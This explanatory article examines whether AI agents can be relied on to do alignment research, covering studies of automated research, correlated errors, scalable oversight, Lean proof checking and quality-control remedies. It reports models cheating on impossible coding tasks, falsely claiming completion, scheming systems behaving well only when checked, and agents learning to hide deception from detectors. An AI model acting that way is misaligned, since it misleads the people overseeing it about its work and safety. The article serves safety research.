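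Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers. This makes a broad search affordable, but the researchers who build the benchmarks must still make sure that a higher score means a safer model.

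### How good are models at AI research in general?

Both Anthropic studies gave agents a score to raise, but much research has no such score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation METR, reports that the abilities models need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

#### Tasks at OpenAI

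OpenAI estimates how often its coding agents complete tasks from its researchers without human help. In October 2026, the estimated success rate was 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, estimated success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

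OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned which tasks suit agents and delegated more of those, the rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved. If they began to delegate harder tasks, the figures would understate the improvement.

Another AI system probably judged whether the tasks succeeded. In the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier made this judgment, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. For example, if 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, leaving out the uncertain tasks gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be between 40% and 60%. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, so the two editions may not be comparable.

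The September edition also reports that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. These figures cover AI research in general, so they don't show how well agents do alignment research.

#### Choosing experiments

Choosing what to try next and carrying it out are separate skills. Anthropic suggests that agents with a poor sense of which ideas are likely to work ("research taste") might make up for it by running many cheap experiments.

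Early trials for the weak-to-strong study fit this suggestion. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents made much less progress, partly because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. The agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow. Without one, they tested an idea with a quick experiment that used little compute before committing to full training. These findings, which Wen and colleagues did not confirm at full scale, suggest that the agents made better choices when they could adjust to early results.

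#### Research without a score

In September, OpenAI reported that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up a tiny share of its agents' output. That share reflects how researchers use the agents and doesn't measure how well the agents would plan if asked.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls agents' poor performance on open-ended research an unresolved bottleneck. Agents that can keep raising a score for days may still struggle when they have no feedback on whether an idea is an improvement.

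## Can automated alignment research be relied on?

Before releasing a new AI system, a developer has to judge whether it will be safe in use. No single score is enough for this, so the developer has to weigh the results of many imperfect tests. Researchers disagree about whether developers can rely on AI agents for this work, even if none of the agents is trying to mislead them.

### Plausible but wrong research

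In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (Demski, 2025), the alignment researcher Abram Demski worries about "slop", a derogatory word for mass-produced, low-quality AI content, that is good enough to fool experts. When Demski described a technical problem to a model and asked for a solution, the proof looked plausible, but one step assumed what it was supposed to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled Demski for a while, and the holes in proofs by OpenAI's newer o1 took longer to find. Demski concluded that models were becoming convincing faster than they were becoming truthful.

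The post quotes a scenario by the researcher John Wentworth. A company asks its AI for a way to align a far more capable system. The answer looks fine at first glance, but nobody can test it without building that system. The company wrongly believes it has solved the problem and goes ahead.

A commenter objected that a model this bad at research would also fail to make AI more capable, so the dangerous system would never exist. Demski replied that developers can quickly test whether an idea improves performance now and discard it if it doesn't. They can't test its long-term effects as quickly, so an idea that seems to work may cause trouble later. This answers the objection without assuming that models are worse at safety research than at other research.

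Demski's evidence is one person's experience with models that are now old. Models have since become much better at mathematics, and computers can check many of their proofs. The worry applies mainly to research that lacks such a check.

### The overall safety assessment

Four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that AI agents' research could convince a developer that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents are not covertly pursuing a hidden objective (scheming).

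In one proposal, each generation of agents helps people study the next. This work produces an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate the probability that the next generation is not scheming. The assessment could be a formal document or as informal as a survey of the company's staff. It has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. If a developer rated a hundred systems as 99% likely to be safe, about 99 of them should be safe.

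Peer review provides almost no evidence about how well people or models combine thousands of papers into one probability, because conferences judge papers one at a time. Anthropic's studies don't provide this evidence either, since they measured methods for fixing particular failures.

#### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, are crisp, meaning that experts can agree on whether the result is right. Fuzzy tasks lack such clear criteria, though people still judge some of them reliably, such as whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues focus on "hard-to-supervise" fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

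An overall safety assessment depends on at least two of these tasks. Researchers can't give a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they have to measure something else, such as its honesty in a test, and judge what that implies. They also have to combine many results that may share the same mistake. Even work that looks well-defined involves judgement. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a suspicious conversation.

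Evidence from conferences supports the premise that experts judge research unreliably when the criteria are vague. Reviewers' ratings of the same paper correlate only weakly, but that could be random error, which averaging more ratings would reduce. The NeurIPS padding experiment is better evidence of a systematic flaw, because averaging more ratings would not remove people's preference for longer reviews.

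Anthropic's results show how much a stand-in measure can mislead. Its agents' best method against deception did far better on the benchmarks than in a separate audit. The audit exposed the problem in that case, but with a more capable system, both measures could be wrong in the same direction.

#### Learning from mistakes

Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't count on correcting bad judgement in time, because a developer might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Science often does recover from bad judgement. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea.

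Mistakes in machine learning papers can take years to correct. In 2025, Bianchi and colleagues reported a serious mistake in an ICLR 2020 paper. A five-year delay in correcting a safety assessment could be disastrous, though it does little harm in a theory paper.

The premise is weaker for today's systems. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Developers can still learn from mistakes with these models, but a method that works on them may fail on a system that hides its intentions better.

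### Errors in individual results

If people reward research that looks right to them, an agent can learn to make mistakes they don't notice. Current models already take shortcuts when a task is hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and, in 29% of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had completed the task.

Studies of papers provide strong evidence that reviewers miss errors. But most of the errors that GPT-6 Astra found in AI agents' papers involved questions with clear answers, such as whether a number came from the experiment named in the paper, and it had the code and logs to check against. There is much less evidence about errors in interpreting a correct number, and this argument depends most on errors of that kind.

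Human research contains errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors by AI agents may be harder to spot.

**Optimisation pressure.** Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent's work contains 90 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 10 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. They catch 83% overall. If training then eliminates the errors they caught, 17 remain, and reviewers catch about 10 of those, or 57%. About 7 errors now get through, compared with 17 before. The research therefore doesn't necessarily get worse when the remaining errors are harder to catch, unless training also teaches the agent to disguise its errors or the polished work makes reviewers less careful. Experiments with planted errors have mostly used papers written by people, so they can't show whether either of these happens.

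**Unfamiliar mistakes.** An agent might make a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, such as saving a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. In papers, invented references to "Firstname Lastname" are odd and easy to recognise, yet they passed at least three reviewers per paper, probably because few reviewers check whether references exist. New types of error are more dangerous than known ones, because people can write software to look for an error once they know about it.

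**Correlated research.** Agents that share training data and weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) may also share mistakes. This premise has the best support. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, two AI reviewers made the same criticism about six times as often as two human reviewers did. Anthropic's agents also soon settled on a few similar approaches unless the researchers gave each agent a different starting point.

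Agents can produce more research than people can read carefully. Conferences have had this problem, and ICLR responded to its latest surge in submissions by reducing the number of reviews per paper. A company can slow its agents down until its reviewers catch up, but it may not want to if its competitors don't slow theirs.

A solution for aligning a superhuman system might rely on concepts that no person understands. The researchers in Anthropic's first study could still understand their agents' ideas, but that may not last. Conferences offer no guide to what reviewers should do if they can't follow an argument.

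### Correct results, wrong conclusion

An overall safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how such agents behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be misleading.

A numerical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is scheming. A safe system is certain to pass each of ten tests, and a scheming one passes each with probability 0.5. If the tests are independent, a scheming system passes all ten with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. When the system passes them all, the developer's estimate that it is scheming drops to about 0.1%.

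Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory behind all ten tests is false, and that a scheming system would then pass every one. The probability that it passes all ten becomes

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101,

and the developer's estimate should be 0.101 / (1 + 0.101), or about 9%. Another hundred tests based on the same theory would leave it at about 9%. A developer who treated the tests as independent would underestimate the risk almost a hundredfold.

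A shared mistake may come from the agents, from biases common to the human reviewers, or from methods everyone in the field uses. It can also appear suddenly. If a new system learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at the same time.

#### Correlated checking

The same problem affects the people or models that check the research. Suppose three reviewers each miss a flaw with probability 0.6. If they work independently, all three miss it with probability 0.6³, or 22%. If in half of all cases they act as one, so that either all notice the flaw or none does, the probability is

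0.5 × 0.6³ + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.408,

or 41%. Adding reviewers of the same kind helps less and less. Ten independent reviewers would all miss the flaw 0.6% of the time, but ten of these correlated reviewers would all miss it 30% of the time.

A weaker reviewer who makes different mistakes can therefore be more useful than another strong one. Two of the correlated reviewers both miss the flaw 48% of the time. A third reviewer of the same kind lowers the chance that all of them miss it to 41%, while one who misses 80% of flaws, but independently of the other two, lowers it to 38%.

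Nobody has measured how often AI checkers of alignment research fail together, so the figure of "half of all cases" is an assumption. The closest evidence is the study by Wei and colleagues, in which a panel of eight models was worth at most three human reviewers. But that study measured ratings of papers, and models might fail together more or less often when they look for a particular flaw.

### How a laboratory differs from a conference

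Much of what conferences have learned about AI-written text hardly matters inside an AI company. Everyone there knows that an agent did the research, so the company doesn't need a detector. It also doesn't need a rule that authors disclose AI use, except when it shows its results to outsiders.

A company can also check far more than a reviewer who has only a PDF. It has the code and can keep a log of every run, so it can discover that an agent reported the best of twenty attempts or attached a number to the wrong experiment. The high miss rates of conference reviewers therefore probably overstate how many of these errors a thorough check inside a company would miss. They are a better estimate for checkers who are rushed and never open the logs.

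Incentives also differ between conferences and companies. Conference authors want their papers accepted, and most reviewers are unpaid. A company can pay people to spend a week checking one result, and those people have good reason to want to know whether the system is dangerous. But the company also wants to release its product, so it would prefer a reassuring result to one that causes a delay. The agents may behave more like conference authors than like colleagues, because their training rewarded them for work that people approved of.

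### Evaluating the output and the process

Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). People can evaluate research by examining the result or how it was produced. A physicist can check the claims in a string theory textbook, while someone else might rely on the authors' reputation and peer review.

Most judgements depend on both what is claimed and who is claiming it. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect seems unable to invent such a story. If the suspect were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. A reviewer who trusts a colleague's honesty can concentrate on finding accidental mistakes, but may not know whether an AI agent deserves the same trust.

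Other AI systems can help people examine an agent's results, an approach called scalable oversight. Two models might argue opposite sides of a question while a person judges, or a model might split a hard question into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the smaller questions remain hard, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to a different one. They also note that existing methods have no good way to combine answers that are probabilities and depend on each other. The first problem does not necessarily rule out the approach, because splitting up a question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. The second is more serious for an overall safety assessment, which consists largely of combining such answers.

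Researchers can evaluate the process by studying how an agent's behaviour carries over from tasks they can judge to tasks they can't. Carlsmith suggests training a model on physics problems of the lowest difficulty and testing it on the next level. Success there would be some evidence of how it would do on a third level that nobody can grade. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can measure the last step directly. That is true of any prediction about untested conditions, and repeated success at smaller steps is still evidence. But this evidence would be weak if the agent were scheming, because the agent could behave well wherever it expected people to check.

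Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a score improved. In normal science, they use experiments or mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue. Carlsmith expects people to evaluate the first two kinds well enough to automate much of alignment research, and then to use the results to evaluate the third kind better.

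Machine learning papers belong to the first two kinds, but reviewers still disagree about them and miss many of their errors. That is a reason for caution, though peer review is only the first test of a result, and Carlsmith bases his optimism on the experiments that follow.

Like Bowkis and colleagues, Carlsmith regards the hardest task, an overall safety assessment, as partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. They disagree about how much of that work people can do themselves. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people won't need major conceptual advances, or much help from AI in making them, to build the first agents that match the best human researchers.

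### Agents no worse than people

Perhaps agents only have to be better than the researchers they would replace, who also make mistakes and want their colleagues' approval. Clymer (2025), in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, argues that developers can hand over safety research once the agents are more capable than people at the task and more trustworthy. To test their ability, a developer could leave the safety research of 2024 out of the agents' training data and see whether they rediscover it.

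The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones can't train an AI to do so. For example, a foundation that underestimates the risk from AI might hold essay contests for criticism of its views, and its judges might always give the prize to someone who says the risk is even smaller. An AI trained on those verdicts would learn to reassure the judges rather than tell them they were wrong.

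Clymer answered that developers could proceed in small steps. An AI that faithfully reproduces three months of an expert's work could help to build one that reproduces six months, then twelve, and so on, with each version checking the next. Errors could accumulate, however. Going from three months to 32 years takes seven doublings. If each had an independent 95% chance of preserving the agent's good judgement, the whole chain would have about a 70% chance of success. Clymer suggested that a varied group of agents could try to notice and repair one another's faults, but did not know whether they would manage it. If they did, the odds would improve, provided the agents did not share the same faults.

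Another commenter doubted that developers could tell whether they were making progress. If they train an agent until a detector no longer finds deception, they may have removed the deception or only taught the agent to hide it. Clymer agreed that this requires great care, but thought that researchers could test one detector against another. Clymer also said that the chain of simulated experts was mainly an illustration, and expects that in practice agents will learn mostly from tasks with checkable answers and then receive some further training on harder tasks. The disagreement is therefore about whether good judgement on the checkable tasks carries over to the harder ones.

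The evidence on AI reviews suggests a gap in Clymer's standard. In the *Nature* study, the leading models' criticisms were about as good as those of the best human reviewer, but the models made the same criticisms as each other far more often than people did. A company could therefore replace each researcher with a better agent and still end up with a worse team. Clymer's comparison works only if it covers the whole team, including the mistakes its members share.

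### Mathematics that a computer can check

AI research is easiest to rely on when nobody has to trust the researcher or the reviewer. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that once mathematicians rewrite a proof as code, Lean can verify it, so they no longer have to check it repeatedly by hand.

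The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that none of the three had Lean code. This is a small example of correlated failure, since anyone who had counted the papers as three separate successes would have lost all three at once. The connection was easy to see here because two of the papers openly relied on the first, but readers get no such warning when papers share an unstated assumption.

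A Lean check establishes that the proof is right for the statement in the code. A person still has to confirm that this statement matches the one in the paper. Xena gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false and no proof of it could pass.

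A mismatch is harder to notice when the Lean code states something true that isn't the paper's result. In OpenAI's release, 290 theorems came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main result. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always stated the main result. It said it was sharing formalisations of many of the proofs and would add more.

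Lean also partly addresses the worry about arguments that people can't follow, because people can rely on a proof checked in Lean without following every line. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. The writer of the Xena post ran out of memory when trying to check it, then succeeded on a 96-core machine that Anthropic provided. But the formal statement of a theorem can also be hard to check. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, another famous theorem, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the writer has not yet met anyone who claims to have carefully checked all of the most intricate ones.

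Alignment researchers can use only part of this method. A program can confirm that a training method raised a model's scores on a set of deception benchmarks. But developers want to know that the model won't deceive people in situations nobody has tested, and no one can yet write that claim as code a computer can check.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

#### Replication

Having another team repeat an experiment from its written description can expose missing details, faulty code and lucky results, but few teams have tried this on AI research. An attempt to replicate 18 published studies of language models suggests that research by humans often fails to replicate, so a failed replication doesn't by itself show that an AI agent was careless.

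Replication is most informative when it changes something important. One of the methods from Anthropic's first study did well on the original task but gave no clear improvement on a production model. A second copy of the same agent, repeating the work with the same data, may repeat the first copy's mistakes.

#### Held-out tests

Tests that the agents never see are the quality control with the most direct supporting evidence from alignment research. When Anthropic's agents optimised a method for a single prompt injection benchmark, it did well there but barely helped on another benchmark for the same failure, so the first benchmark alone would have made the method look successful.

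A hidden test fails if it shares a flaw with the visible test, as some did in Anthropic's first study. Each test also stops being independent once agents use its results to choose a method, so a company needs a supply of new tests.

Researchers can also use hidden answers to test judgement. Carlsmith suggests using completed research that the agents have not seen, as do Bowkis and colleagues. For example, physicists who don't specialise in string theory could try to reach its recent results with the help of AI, and specialists would know whether they had succeeded. This would test whether a method of oversight helps people who can't judge the work themselves. The results would apply to alignment only if its hard questions resemble those in fields where someone knows the answer.

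#### Planted errors

A company can insert known errors into research and count how many its checkers find. When researchers did this with papers, GPT-5.5 found considerably more errors with long instructions than with a one-sentence request. Without such a test, a company might not realise how much the instructions matter.

To be reasonably confident that its checkers catch 95% of errors like the planted ones, a company would need them to find every one of at least 59 planted errors. Checkers that catch only 95% of errors would still find all 59 about 5% of the time.

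The main limitation is that this evidence covers only errors like these. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every AI checker missed were all omissions. An omission in a safety assessment might be an entire type of dangerous behaviour that nobody thought to test. People can verify a gap that a checker reports, but they can't verify its report that nothing is missing. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team use an agent to hide errors across a collection of papers while another team tries to find them, which would be closer to the real task than planting one error in one paper.

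#### Reviewers of different origin

Companies can use review panels that combine people with models from several developers. The *Nature* study is good evidence for mixed panels, since replacing one human reviewer with an AI hardly reduced the variety of criticisms. Panels of models alone do worse. Wei's study also suggests that reviewers should record their judgements before seeing anyone else's, because reading each other's reviews made the models agree more without making them more accurate by human standards.

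Different reviewers can't correct an assumption they all share. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that Bayesian belief networks might help. Safety engineers use these diagrams to show which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions, but a diagram can contain only the dependencies that someone has noticed. Basing the assessment on fewer papers would make the dependencies easier to trace, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that a developer who lets an agent choose the most important papers has to trust its choice. They suggest having an agent write a few new papers that summarize a large body of research, then testing whether a second agent can predict the conclusions of the original papers from the new papers alone.

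#### Records of how a result came about

There is good evidence that access to logs and code helps catch some errors. It made AI auditors much more accurate and let Alfaqeeh's automatic checker trace many of the numbers in agents' papers. But these records can show only where a number came from, and a perfectly documented experiment may still measure the wrong thing.

The records should also include failed attempts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes what the company published with its manuscripts, including ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing power used and statistics on the problems attempted. The model had received about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it made progress on roughly one in eleven.

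Alignment research needs a full count of attempts more than mathematics does, because the best of many experimental scores may be due to luck, while a valid proof is valid however many attempts it took. A company can have its own servers record every run, so that the count doesn't depend on what the agent reports.
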